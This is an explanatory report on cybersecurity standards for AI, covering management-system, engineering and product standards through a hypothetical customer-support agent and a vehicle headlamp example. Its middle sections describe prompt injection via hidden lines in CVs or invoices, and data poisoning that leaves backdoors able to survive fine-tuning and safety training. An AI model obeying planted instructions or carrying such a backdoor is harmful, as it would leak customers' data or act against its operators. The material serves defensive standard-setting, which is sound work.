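# Cybersecurity standards for AI systems: management systems, lifecycle engineering and certification

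## What is a cybersecurity standard, and what is new about securing AI?

A cybersecurity standard is a published document in which a recognised body sets out how to protect computer systems and the information in them from attack. Some standards specify technical details, such as how to encrypt a message. Others cover who in a company is responsible for security, how engineers look for threats, what they have to write down and what an outsider may inspect. Companies use this second kind to organise their security and to show customers and regulators that they have done so. Standards bodies are now writing versions for artificial intelligence, because a trained model can fail under attack in ways that an ordinary program cannot.

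### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are worldwide bodies that publish jointly on information technology, which is why names like ISO/IEC 27001 have two prefixes. SAE International, an association of engineers, writes standards for vehicles, some of them jointly with ISO. The European Union recognises three European standards bodies: CEN, its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI, which began in telecommunications. CEN and CENELEC often adopt ISO or IEC texts and write their own only where they find a gap, according to *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a survey for the EU's cybersecurity agency. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, but much of what it publishes on AI is advice. *Adversarial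 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, states that it has no force of law.

Committees write standards by consensus, which takes years. A European draft goes to the national standards bodies of 34 countries for comment, and if it passes, those bodies must adopt it unchanged. A draft on the security of AI systems, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), reached the comment stage in May 2026, three years after the European Commission asked for standards to support its AI law. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's research service, had already reported in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that the work was running late and that committees were struggling to agree even on what each standard should cover.

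The drafting rules give certain verbs exact meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement. Anyone who claims to follow the standard has to meet it, and an auditor who finds it unmet records a failure. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a company can set aside. "May" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility. The rules come from the directives that ISO and IEC issue to their committees. KANBrief (2015), the newsletter of a German commission on workplace safety and standards, warns that a careless choice of verb leaves users unsure what they are required to do. ETSI bars the word "must" except in quotations, a rule it prints at the front of *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). When the CEN-CENELEC drafters copied the EU's legal definition of an AI system, they changed "may" to "can" in a phrase about systems adapting after deployment, because "may" in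 a standard gives permission.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Standards are not binding by themselves, but customers often require them. A bank buying software, for example, can require in the contract that the supplier hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and a supplier without one loses the sale. Legislators can also require the work a standard describes, as regulators have done for cars.

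The EU has its own type of standard, the harmonised standard. A law sets out in general terms what a product has to achieve. The European Commission then asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI for a standard that specifies how to achieve it, assesses the result, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. The Commission stresses that using the standard is voluntary. A manufacturer may choose another technical solution, but it then has to show for itself that the solution meets the requirements, which is slower and less certain.

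The presumption extends only to what the standard covers, and KAN, the German commission behind the newsletter, warns in *Presumption of conformity* that a reference in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect. The JRC points out that a document containing only recommendations ("should") cannot confer the presumption, because it has no requirements to conform to. Many European standards are also not harmonised. ETSI's baseline for AI is a full European Standard, but the catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no directive or regulation for it. A company that follows it may well be more secure and may impress its customers, but it gains no legal presumption.

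### What a standard examines

A hypothetical company sells a customer-support agent to online shops. The company took a large language model that another firm had trained and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on records of past support conversations. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can issue refunds.

A shop thinking of buying the agent might want to know whether the company is well run, whether its engineers worked carefully, or whether the agent can withstand attack. There is a different kind of standard for each question.

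A **management-system standard** sets requirements for the organisation. The best-known example, ISO/IEC 27001, deals with information security and covers policy, responsibilities, the handling of risks, internal audits and the correction of faults. ISO/IEC 42001 does the same for an organisation's use and development of AI. The two fit together easily because ISO requires all management-system standards to share the same clause numbers, headings and core text (ISO, 2021). An auditor checking the company against such a standard reads records and interviews staff, but may never test how the agent responds to hostile messages.

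An **engineering standard** covers the development work on a particular product. ISO/SAE 21434, for road vehicles, prescribes activities and documents from the first concept to the end of support. An assessor applying this kind of standard to the support agent would look for evidence that somebody considered what a malicious customer could make the agent do, and for a record of what the engineers did about it.

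A **product standard** applies to the finished item. Under ISO/IEC 15408, usually called the Common Criteria, a laboratory evaluates one version of a product against a list of security functions. This comes closest to what the shop wants to know. But the result applies only to the version tested, and the company may fine-tune its agent again next month.

These kinds of standard overlap (a Common Criteria evaluation also covers how the developer worked), but the choice between them has consequences. The JRC found that existing international standards on AI mostly address risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the EU's AI law is meant to protect the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. An agent that reveals a customer's home address to a stranger might harm the customer badly but the company very little, so a risk process that counts only the company's losses would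 rank that leak near the bottom.

### The life of an AI system

Security work has to follow the system through its whole life, and AI adds some stages that ordinary software lacks. The most widely used list is in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an agreement among governments, revised in 2024. Its seven phases look like this at the example company:

| Stage | What the company does |
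|---|---|
| Design | Decides what the agent is for, which base model to use and which tools to give it |
| Data collection | Gathers and cleans past support conversations |
| Training | Fine-tunes the base model on them |
| Testing | Checks the agent's answers, including its answers to hostile messages |
| Deployment | Connects the agent to a shop's order and payment systems |
| Operation | Watches its behaviour, handles incidents, updates it |
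| Retirement | Switches it off and disposes of the model and the data |

The OECD adds that these phases often repeat and need not come in order, which matters for security. If the company feeds last month's conversations back into training, anyone who can message the agent can also add text to its training data.

### Attacks that ordinary software does not face

An AI system is still software on a server, and an attacker with a stolen password can break in without knowing anything about machine learning. Bezombes and colleagues argue that general security standards therefore apply to AI, given some guidance on how to use them, but that parts of the subject are still too much a matter of research to standardise fully. The older standards do not cover attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data and responds to input. Vassilev and colleagues' definitions of these attacks have become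 a common reference.

Two of these attacks happen before the system goes into use. In **data poisoning**, the attacker controls part of the training data and uses it to change how the model behaves. Developers of large models collect text from many public sources, so an attacker has many places to plant data, and a fairly small share of the training data can be enough. In **model poisoning**, the attacker tampers with the model itself. The example company is exposed to this through its supplier, because the base model could contain a **poisoned pre-trained component**. Either attack can leave a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that changes the model's behavior only when a certain word or pattern appears in its input. Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the testers do not know which word or pattern activates it.

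Other attacks target the system while it is running. An **adversarial example** is an input that somebody has altered to make the model get it wrong. In a classic case from image recognition, small changes to a stop sign led a vision system to read it as a speed limit sign. The attacker exploits a small error in where the model draws the line between one kind of sign and another, and doesn't need a conventional software bug or a break-in to do so.

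**Extraction** attacks try to obtain information. By querying a model, an attacker may get it to reproduce pieces of its training data, which for the support agent could include the names and complaints of real customers. Queries can also reveal details of the model's design or its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An attacker may instead break into the server and copy the whole weights file. Ordinary security controls apply to this theft, but the file is an unusual target because it gives the attacker the model itself, along with whatever it has memorised.

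**Prompt injection** is the attack that most concerns companies like the one in the example. A language model receives its input as one stretch of text, which contains both the developer's instructions ("help customers with their orders") and material from outsiders. In prompt injection, the outside material includes instructions and the model follows them. The injection is *direct* when the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the chat, and *indirect* when the attacker plants them in something the system will read later, such as a web page or a document. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. For the support agent, the equivalent is a hidden line about refunds in an order note or an attached invoice, which an attacker can plant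 without an account on the system.

### Why a model cannot be patched like a program

When engineers find a flaw in ordinary software, they can usually trace it to particular lines of code, rewrite them, test the result and send out an update. Many routine security practices, from public lists of known flaws to deadlines for fixing them, depend on this. A flaw in a trained model can't be traced to lines of code in this way, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, none of them written by hand. The developers can train the model further to discourage a bad response, but the new training may miss close variants of the attack and can change the model's behaviour elsewhere, so they have to test the whole model again.

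Poisoning can be hard to undo. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have built backdoors into pre-trained models that survived both fine-tuning by a later user and additional safety training. So the example company cannot assume that its own fine-tuning has removed any backdoor in the base model. Finding poisoned items in a large training set may be very difficult, and the tools that scan software for vulnerabilities do not detect a poisoned model. Some methods remove the influence of particular data without retraining the model from scratch, but developers first have to know which data to remove.

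Prompt injection is a more fundamental problem, which David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains by comparing it with SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with queries that mark the user's text as data, so the database can never run it as a command, and the attack is now rare. A language model has no equivalent safeguard, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without a built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions or label outside material, and both make attacks harder. Filters that block known phrases help less, because attackers can keep rewording them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

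The company can, however, patch the software around the model as often as it likes. David C favours a rule under which a model reading text from some party has only that party's privileges. A stranger cannot issue refunds, so an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. A few lines of conventional code can enforce this, or cap the size of any refund, regardless of the model's output. If the remaining risk is too high, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

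This changes what a standard can reasonably require. A rule that a product shall contain no known vulnerabilities makes sense for a web server, but a language model that reads outside text would fail it from the start. CEN-CENELEC accepts in its draft that nobody can fully eliminate the risks specific to AI, and asks for an "appropriate" level of security. The company then has to show that it looked for attacks, limited the damage they could do and had good grounds for accepting the remaining risk, and somebody has to judge whether those grounds are sufficient.

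## What must a company do under a management-system standard?

Under a management-system standard, the company's managers are the first to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The standard specifies how they reach that judgement, who approves it and what happens when something goes wrong. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an information security management system (ISMS), and ISO/IEC 42001 requires an artificial intelligence management system (AIMS). Each system consists of policies, people and records, and a company could run one with spreadsheets.

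*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) places both standards in the same **plan-do-check-act** cycle. Roughly, clauses 4 to 7 cover planning, clause 8 covers doing the work, clause 9 covers checking it and clause 10 covers correcting it. India adopted the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection — Information Security Management Systems — Requirements* (2023). Under its first clause, a company that claims conformity may not leave out any requirement in clauses 4 to 10, though the list of controls in Annex A is more flexible.

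### Scope and leadership

The company that sells the support agent first works out what could affect its security and whose requirements it has to consider, including those of the shops that buy the agent, the shops' customers and the data-protection authorities. Under the standard, the company decides the answers itself. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Amendment No. 1 to IS/ISO/IEC 27001 : 2022* (2024) requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue, and a company that considers the question and decides it is not has complied.

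Next the company writes down the scope, meaning the parts of the business that the ISMS covers. The public *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023) from Visma Verzuim, a Dutch software firm, gives a broad scope that includes customer information in the development, hosting, maintenance, consultancy, sales and support of its online products, plus the firm's own corporate information. The support company could choose a narrower scope, such as hosting alone, as long as it considered how hosting depends on the work left outside. The team that fine-tunes the model would then fall outside the ISMS, and a shop would learn this only by reading the scope statement.

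Top management has to set a security policy, provide the money and staff, and build security into the company's ordinary processes. It must also assign responsibility for keeping the ISMS in line with the standard and for reporting on its performance. In a small company, one person may do both.

### From a risk to a control

The company must set its risk criteria, including how much risk it will accept, and use an assessment method that gives consistent results when different people repeat it. It then identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information (roughly, whether outsiders can read it, tamper with it or cut off access to it) and assigns each risk an owner. It assesses each risk's consequences and realistic likelihood, compares the result with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

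Suppose the support company sorts risks into three levels. It accepts low risks, lets a department head accept medium ones in writing, and requires engineers to reduce high ones before release. Its risk register includes a prompt injection in which an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, causing the agent to fetch another customer's order and reveal that customer's home address. The head of product owns this risk. The company rates the consequence as moderate, since a shop might cancel its contract, and the likelihood as high, since anyone can send an invoice. Under the company's rules, that combination is a high risk.

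The company could avoid the risk by refusing attachments, share the cost through insurance, or accept the risk if its criteria allowed. It decides to reduce the risk. Engineers write conventional code that returns only the logged-in customer's orders, whatever the model requests. Before each release, testers also send the agent invoices with hidden instructions.

The standard does not require the company to consult Annex A until this point. The annex lists 93 controls: 37 organisational, 8 for people, 14 physical and 34 technological. They range from background checks on new staff to synchronised clocks. The company can take controls from any source or design its own, and uses the annex to check that it has not forgotten a necessary one. *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022), a practitioner's commentary on the standard's previous edition, describes the annex as a completeness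 test and criticises the notes to that edition for presenting the annex as both comprehensive and not exhaustive. The 2022 edition no longer calls the annex comprehensive and describes it as "a list of possible information security controls".

The check helps the support company notice that nobody has yet decided who may switch the agent off at night, because controls 5.24 and 5.26 cover planning for incidents and responding to them. But none of the annex's 93 controls mentions machine learning, so the company could complete the check without considering poisoned training data.

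The company records its choices in a **Statement of Applicability**. This lists the controls it needs, why it needs them and whether they are in place, and gives a reason for leaving out any Annex A control. Visma Verzuim's version has columns for whether a control applies, the justification and the status. A few rows for the support company might look like this:

| Annex A control | Applies? | Justification | Status |
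|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 Information access restriction | Yes | Stops the agent fetching other customers' orders | In place |
| 8.29 Security testing | Yes | Shows whether the agent obeys hidden instructions | In place |
| 5.26 Response to incidents | Yes | Somebody must be able to switch the agent off | Planned for March |
| 7.12 Cabling security | No | Staff work from home and the company rents its servers | Excluded |
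| 8.11 Data masking | No | The agent uses full addresses to answer delivery questions | Excluded |

Under ISO/IEC 27001, an exclusion has to fit the company's own risk assessment; the standard has no list of acceptable reasons. Leaving out cabling is easy to defend, although the company still has to manage its cloud provider under control 5.23. Leaving out security testing would contradict the company's treatment of the invoice risk, and an auditor would record a failure. The decision on data masking (hiding part of the data) is more debatable. A control can also be necessary but not yet in place, as the third row shows, if the company says so in the statement and has a plan.

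The last step is a treatment plan. The risk owner has to approve both the plan and the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains after treatment. Here, a hidden instruction could still make the agent put the current customer's address into a link to the attacker's website. That would expose one customer at a time and cost the company little, so the company rates the residual risk as low and the head of product signs off.

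### Running, checking and correcting

The company now carries out the plan and records the results. It must repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals, and also when significant changes are proposed or occur. Replacing the base model would surely count as significant. It is less clear whether weekly fine-tuning on new conversations would, and the standard has no rule for it, so the company should write its own. Without one, it could fine-tune the agent every week for a year without repeating the assessment.

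The company also chooses what to measure, such as how many of the hidden instructions in its tests the agent obeys. Internal auditors, who must be impartial, check whether staff follow both the standard and the company's own rules. Suppose they find that two releases went out without the invoice tests. The company must first test those releases, then find out why the tests were missed. In this case, the only person who could run them was on holiday. The company looks for other jobs that depend on one person, changes its release software to reject any version without test results, and later checks that the change worked. It keeps evidence of what went wrong and what it did in response.

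Top management reviews the whole ISMS at planned intervals, looking at audit results, trends in failures, outside feedback and the state of the treatment plan. It then decides what to improve.

The auditors in this example found that the testers had not run one of the tests. If the testers had run every test and the agent had obeyed a third of the hidden instructions, the company would have to judge that result against its own criteria, because ISO/IEC 27001 sets no pass mark.

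### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO and IEC published the AI standard in December 2023, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. Its clauses follow the same order, so the support company can reuse its audits, reviews and procedures for correcting faults. The company adds an AI policy and AI objectives, and determines its role for each AI system. It is a customer for the base model, and a developer and provider for the finished agent.

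The larger difference is whose losses the company must consider. ISO/IEC 27001 requires it to assess the consequences of a risk without specifying for whom, while ISO/IEC 42001 names the organisation, individuals and societies. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an **AI system impact assessment**, a documented study of how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. The guidance suggests considering effects on legal position, life opportunities, physical and psychological well-being and human rights, with attention to groups such as children and elderly people. For the support agent, the company might ask whether customers who write poor English get worse answers, or how the agent would affect the shops' human support staff.

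The impact assessment changes the result for the leaked address. A customer may have moved house to escape a violent partner. The company would still lose little if the agent revealed her address, but she could be in danger. The company has to include this finding in its risk assessment, and the residual risk no longer looks low. It decides that the agent will show only the street name and let customers confirm the rest. The engineers remove full addresses from the data the agent receives, and data masking changes from "No" to "Yes" in the Statement of Applicability. The company could have reasoned the same way under ISO/IEC 27001, and privacy law might have required it to. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company that fails to consider the harm to the customer does not conform. The company still decides how much weight to give that harm.

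ISO/IEC 42001 has its own Annex A, with 38 controls under nine headings. The headings contain ten objectives, because the one on the life cycle has two, though people often count nine.

| Heading (number of controls) | What the support company would do | Bearing on security |
|---|---|---|
| Policies (3) | Write and review an AI policy | Indirect: it should fit the security policy |
| Internal organisation (2) | Assign roles and give staff a way to report concerns | Indirect: the guidance suggests a security role |
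| Resources (5) | List the data, tools, computers and people behind the agent | Indirect: the list shows what needs protection |
| Impacts (4) | Assess effects on customers and society | Partial: security and privacy are among the effects |
| Life cycle (9) | Specify, document, test, deploy and monitor the agent, and keep logs | Direct, but mainly in the guidance |
| Data (5) | Record where the training conversations came from and check their quality | Direct: the records help trace poisoned data |
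| Information for others (4) | Give users information, take reports of harm and plan notices of incidents | Partial: incidents include data breaches |
| Use (3) | Keep the agent to its intended use | Slight |
| Third parties (3) | Divide responsibilities with the model's supplier and the shops | Indirect: supplier checks can cover a poisoned model |

The company may exclude any of these controls if it justifies the exclusion in a Statement of Applicability. Under the standard, the justification can be that the risk assessment shows no need for the control, or that no law or other outside obligation requires it.

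None of the 38 controls contains the word "security". The topic comes up mainly in Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls. Under the guidance on monitoring, a company should identify security threats specific to AI. The examples given are data poisoning, model stealing and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's responses), but not prompt injection. The company has to consider this guidance, but it may implement a control differently and need not justify that in its Statement of Applicability. An auditor therefore has little basis for recording a failure when a company has considered the guidance and done something else.

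Annex D refers companies to ISO/IEC 27001 for a thorough treatment of security. A company could follow both standards without finding a control written specifically for prompt injection. It would have to identify the attack in its own risk assessment, and an auditor who did not know about the attack might not notice if it was missing.

### The company sets its own limits

Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a level of security for the product. ISO/IEC 27001 is, by its own description, a basis for assessing whether an organisation can meet its *own* security requirements. Dhiman reads ISO/IEC 42001 the same way and concludes that context, contract or law has to define what counts as a high or unacceptable risk.

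One reason for this design is that standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 have to fit organisations of any type, size or nature. A hospital and a three-person games studio, for example, can't sensibly share a limit on acceptable downtime. *Information security management standards*, by Siponen and Willison, examined four earlier security guidelines, including forerunners of the ISO/IEC 27000 series, and found them too generic to reflect organisations' different security needs. Requiring each company to assess its own risks partly solves this problem, because the company then tailors the standard to its own needs, but how well it does so depends on how much its staff know.

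The design also adapts well to new technology. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 came out a month before ChatGPT and contains nothing about language models, yet a company can use its risk process to handle the hidden instruction in the invoice. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* found few new requirements in clauses 4 to 10 after nine years. The list of controls changed much more, shrinking from 114 to 93, of which 11 were new. A standard that set a maximum success rate for a particular attack would need revising far more often, and a committee that takes years to agree could not keep it current.

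The objection is that two companies can both follow the standard and differ greatly in security. Suppose a competitor of the support company tolerates fifty leaked customer records a year and tests its agent every January, while the support company tolerates none and tests before every release. Both have written criteria, applied them consistently and corrected departures from them. Data-protection law may well forbid the competitor's limit, and ISO/IEC 27001 requires a commitment to meet applicable requirements, but the standard itself sets no limit on leaked records.

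A company may also have a process that doesn't achieve its purpose. *Information Security Standards Focus on the Existence of Process, Not Its Content*, an opinion article, criticized security standards in general for this. Paradox.ai, which sells hiring chatbots to large employers, is an example. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reported that the company announced in 2019 that it had passed an ISO 27001 audit and another security audit. In 2025 two researchers guessed the password "123456" on an old test account for McDonald's and gained access to a system with 64 million records. Paradox.ai responded that the researchers had viewed only five chats with applicants' information, and that nobody else had used the account since 2019. Its annual penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in, had missed the account. Asked about the 2019 audit, the company said it had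 not held its contractors to its internal security standards at that time.

Experts who spoke to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, named ISO 27001 among the frameworks that describe the processes missing in this case, such as regular reviews of access rights to catch dormant accounts. But Paradox.ai had to keep reviewing every account year after year, and an audit in 2019 could not guarantee that it would. A single failure doesn't show how often certified companies fall short, or whether they do better than uncertified ones.

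Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, tried to measure the difference between meeting the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and meeting them well. They turned clauses 4 to 10 into 159 audit questions and added a rating for how mature each practice was, including whether staff carried it out consistently, monitored it and improved it. They then applied the method to an invented operator of self-driving vehicles, which conformed on 89.9% of the items. Only 34.3% of the conforming items reached the researchers' "high assurance" category, and the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other reasonable definitions of that category. The example shows that an auditor can correctly mark a requirement as met when the practice behind it is still weak, but because the operator is invented, the figures don't measure how real companies perform.

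The criteria a company sets for accepting risk work best when the company itself would also suffer the loss. A company that might lose its own trade secrets has good reason to set a strict limit on risk, but the support company has less reason to set one for its customers' addresses.

Customers and regulators can supply the missing limit. Both standards require the company to determine what these parties demand and to commit to meeting the requirements that apply. If a shop's contract requires human approval for refunds above €50 and calls for tests for hidden instructions before every release, those terms become requirements that the management system must address. The company's auditors can then check its work against the shop's limits.

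## What must engineers do at each stage of a product's life?

Engineering standards explain how to turn a feared attack into a test that would catch it. ISO/IEC 27001 does not, and neither does a shop's contract, even if it requires the support company to test for hidden instructions before every release. The fullest example of an engineering standard is ISO/SAE 21434, which covers the electronics and software in road vehicles. IEC 62443-4-1 is its counterpart for industrial control equipment.

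Clauses 5 to 14 of ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) range from a company's general rules to the end of support for a product, and clause 15 contains methods for assessing risk. Each activity produces a document or other result, called a **work product**. Some work products are mandatory inputs to a later phase, so if a team skips one, its colleagues can't do that later work properly. The clause numbers don't set the order of work, and some activities continue throughout the product's life.

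The standard does not prescribe any particular technology. A carmaker has to show that it identified the threats and dealt with them, but it may choose its own encryption, network design and test tools.

### Following a headlamp through the clauses

*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) works through a headlamp system that the standard uses as an example. When the driver turns on the lights, a control unit sends a "lamp request" over the car's internal network to the switch that powers the lamp. A camera detects oncoming cars so the system can dip the beam. A gateway connects this network to the rest of the car, including a navigation unit with Bluetooth and a mobile connection.

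VDA's *Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), a guide from the German carmakers' association, lists 34 work products for clauses 5 to 14. The main ones for the headlamp would be these:

| Clause | What people do | Main work product | Who relies on it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Organisation | Set rules, train staff, manage software tools | Security policy, rules and processes | Every project team |
| 6 Project | Plan the work, collect the evidence, approve release | Cybersecurity plan and cybersecurity case | Assessors and the manager who approves release |
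| 7 Suppliers | Divide the work between companies | Interface agreement | Engineers at both companies |
| 8 Monitoring | Look for new attacks and analyse flaws | Vulnerability analysis | The teams that write updates and handle incidents |
| 9 Concept | Define the system, assess threats, set goals | Cybersecurity goals and concept | Developers of each component |
| 10 Development | Write detailed requirements, build, test | Specifications and test reports | The validation team and the factory |
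| 11 Validation | Check the goals in the complete vehicle | Validation report | The authors of the cybersecurity case |
| 12 Production | Keep manufacturing from adding weaknesses | Production control plan | Factory staff |
| 13 Operation | Respond to incidents, deliver updates | Incident response plan | The response team and suppliers |
| 14 End of support | Announce the end, retire the product safely | Procedures for announcing it | Vehicle owners and business customers |

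### From a goal to a test

At the concept stage, engineers first identify the harm an attack could cause. In the headlamp example, the lights go out while the car is travelling at medium speed at night, and the car hits a tree. An attacker could cause this by breaking into the navigation unit over Bluetooth and sending a forged lamp request through the gateway. The engineers rate the risk in a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) and decide how to treat it. If they accept the risk or share it with another party, they record the reasons in a **cybersecurity claim**. If they decide to reduce it, they write a **cybersecurity goal**, which here might be that no outsider can switch off the headlamps with a forged message.

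That goal is too general to build or test, so the engineers divide it into requirements and assign each to a component. For example, the lamp switch shall reject any request unless it can verify that the control unit sent it, and the gateway shall block lamp requests from the navigation unit. During development, the lamp's supplier adds detail. It might specify that each request carry a code computed with a secret key, plus a counter to stop an attacker from replaying a recorded message. Another supplier could meet the same goal with a separate wire between the control unit and the lamp.

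Testers then work from the requirements. Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, gives the standard's list of methods for deriving test cases:

- **Analysis of requirements:** the testers check each thing the requirement states, such as whether the switch rejects a request with a wrong code.
- **Equivalence classes:** they group inputs that the software should treat alike (correct code, wrong code, no code) and test examples from each group.
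- **Boundary values:** they test the edges of a range, such as the moment when the counter reaches its maximum and restarts from zero.
- **Error guessing:** they use their experience of what tends to go wrong.

Because the documents refer to one another, an engineer can trace a failed test back to the requirement, the goal and the collision. If the carmaker replaces the gateway, engineers can also find the gateway's requirements, trace forwards to the tests and repeat them.

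These tests are *verification*, which checks that the parts meet their requirements. *Validation* checks whether the goals hold in the complete vehicle. Even if every component passes its tests, the car might still have a route to the lamp that nobody thought of when writing the requirements, perhaps through the diagnostic connector that garages use. VDA makes the carmaker responsible for validation and suggests that the carmaker may run its own penetration test.

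### Dividing the work with a supplier

The carmaker may never see the lamp switch's source code, and the switch supplier doesn't know what else is on the vehicle's network. They therefore need a **cybersecurity interface agreement**, which specifies who does each activity and what information they exchange. Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, notes that the standard requires these agreements between customers and suppliers along the whole supply chain, so the switch supplier also needs one with its chip supplier.

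VDA's guide includes a template for the agreement that lists which company is responsible for each work product and whether the other company approves the result, supports the work or only receives information. The carmaker is responsible for the vehicle's TARA. The lamp supplier carries out its own generic TARA, based on assumptions about the car, and uses it to check the carmaker's goals. The supplier also writes the component's specification and test reports.

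For most documents, VDA suggests that the supplier deliver a short version and let the carmaker read the full one on site. This protects trade secrets, and a full TARA would also help an attacker. But the carmaker then has to judge the risk to the vehicle partly from summaries. In *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434*, Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023) knew of no common format for exchanging TARA results, and found that companies struggled to decide what to share and to keep their assessments consistent. They drew on their own project work and discussions with practitioners at at least seven automotive companies. They also argue that the agreement must stay in force long after development, because someone may find a flaw in the lamp switch when the car is ten years old.

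### The cybersecurity case

By the time the headlamp is ready for production, the project has dozens of documents. Somebody must then make the **cybersecurity case**, a structured argument that the product is secure enough to sell, with the work products as evidence.

The case for the headlamp might start with the claim that no outsider can switch off the lights with a forged message. Test reports support the claim that the switch rejects forged requests. The production control plan supports the claim that every car gets its own secret key, and the monitoring records show that somebody is watching for new attacks.

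Writing all this down in one place can expose mistakes that are hard to spot in any single document. For example, the developers might assume that every car has a different key, while the factory plans to install the same key in all of them. The tests would still pass, but an attacker who extracted the key from one scrapped headlamp could forge messages for every car of that model.

The supplier writes a case for the lamp, and the carmaker can use it in the case for the vehicle. VDA's template calls for a summary of the evidence and the reason why the remaining risk is not unreasonable. As with management-system standards, a weakness is that the company that wants to sell the product is still the one that first judges what is unreasonable. But because the reasoning is written down, an outsider can challenge a particular step.

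An independent assessor may do that, but the standard lets a company skip the assessment if it justifies the decision and someone independent reviews it. Wooderson outlines a proposal to require an assessment for every product with serious risks. For the most serious risks, the assessor would come from outside the department that wrote the documents and would not depend on it for management, money or permission to release.

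### After the car leaves the factory

The developers also write requirements for the later stages, and the factory uses them in its production control plan. For the headlamp, the plan might include installing the keys correctly and disabling a debugging port that engineers used during development.

Monitoring continues until support ends. Staff choose sources of information, such as security notices from the maker of the Bluetooth chip, and set triggers for a closer look. If a notice describes a flaw in the navigation unit's Bluetooth software, an analyst checks whether an attacker could use the flaw to reach the lamp. The company then fixes it or records why it does not need to. When support is about to end, VDA expects the carmaker and supplier to warn each other of anything that limits their ability to react, and the carmaker needs a procedure for telling owners.

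Grimm and colleagues found this part of the standard weaker than the part on design. They compared it with two established guides to handling incidents in ordinary IT, one from NIST and one from Carnegie Mellon University. In ISO/SAE 21434, incident handling starts with analysing a vulnerability. In practice, a carmaker may see headlamps going out before it knows which flaw the attacker is using, and it should contain the attack before looking for the flaw. They also found no dedicated step for learning from incidents, and only a side note about updating threat scenarios as new information arrives. A carmaker could therefore have an excellent TARA on the day of release and never revise it, although UN Regulation 155, the vehicle security regulation, requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current.

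### The old guidebook and the next edition

The standard replaced SAE International's 2016 *Cybersecurity Guidebook for Cyber-Physical Vehicle Systems* (J3061). The guidebook included appendices on vehicle security research since 2004 and on available test tools. ISO and SAE completely reworked its contents and structure for the 2021 standard.

In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the joint ISO and SAE working group, expected in December 2025 that work on the second edition would start in 2026 and take at least three years, which means 2029 at the earliest. The group has decided to keep the standard's scope and structure. It plans more guidance on assessing a component when engineers have only partial information about the vehicle, with at least two worked examples so that companies do not treat a single one as a blueprint.

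The group also left systems outside the vehicle to other standards. That decision looks awkward given the University of Gothenburg's *Your car’s weakest spot may not be in the car*. Researchers there and at Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 vulnerabilities reported in automotive software between 2022 and 2024. They found that, compared with the previous decade, the flaws had shifted from the car's own computers to the apps and cloud services connected to it. Carmakers will have to combine several standards to cover what may be attackers' easiest route.

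Engineers will get more guidance on testing before then. Wooderson's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) describes the standard's requirements on verification and validation as "very high-level". ISO/SAE TR 8477, a technical report that the group began in 2023, will explain how to meet those requirements without adding new ones. It will refer to SAE International's *Cybersecurity Testing, Verification, and Validation Methods* (2025), a 90-page survey of test methods. The second edition of the standard will incorporate the technical report.

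Wooderson expected the technical report in early 2026, but it still appears to be unpublished. *Road vehicles*, an undated project page from the German standards body DIN, lists it as a draft. Krzeszewski (2024) planned to publish a companion document on assurance levels in July 2025, but DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) still listed it as a draft a year later.

### Putting the support agent through the same stages

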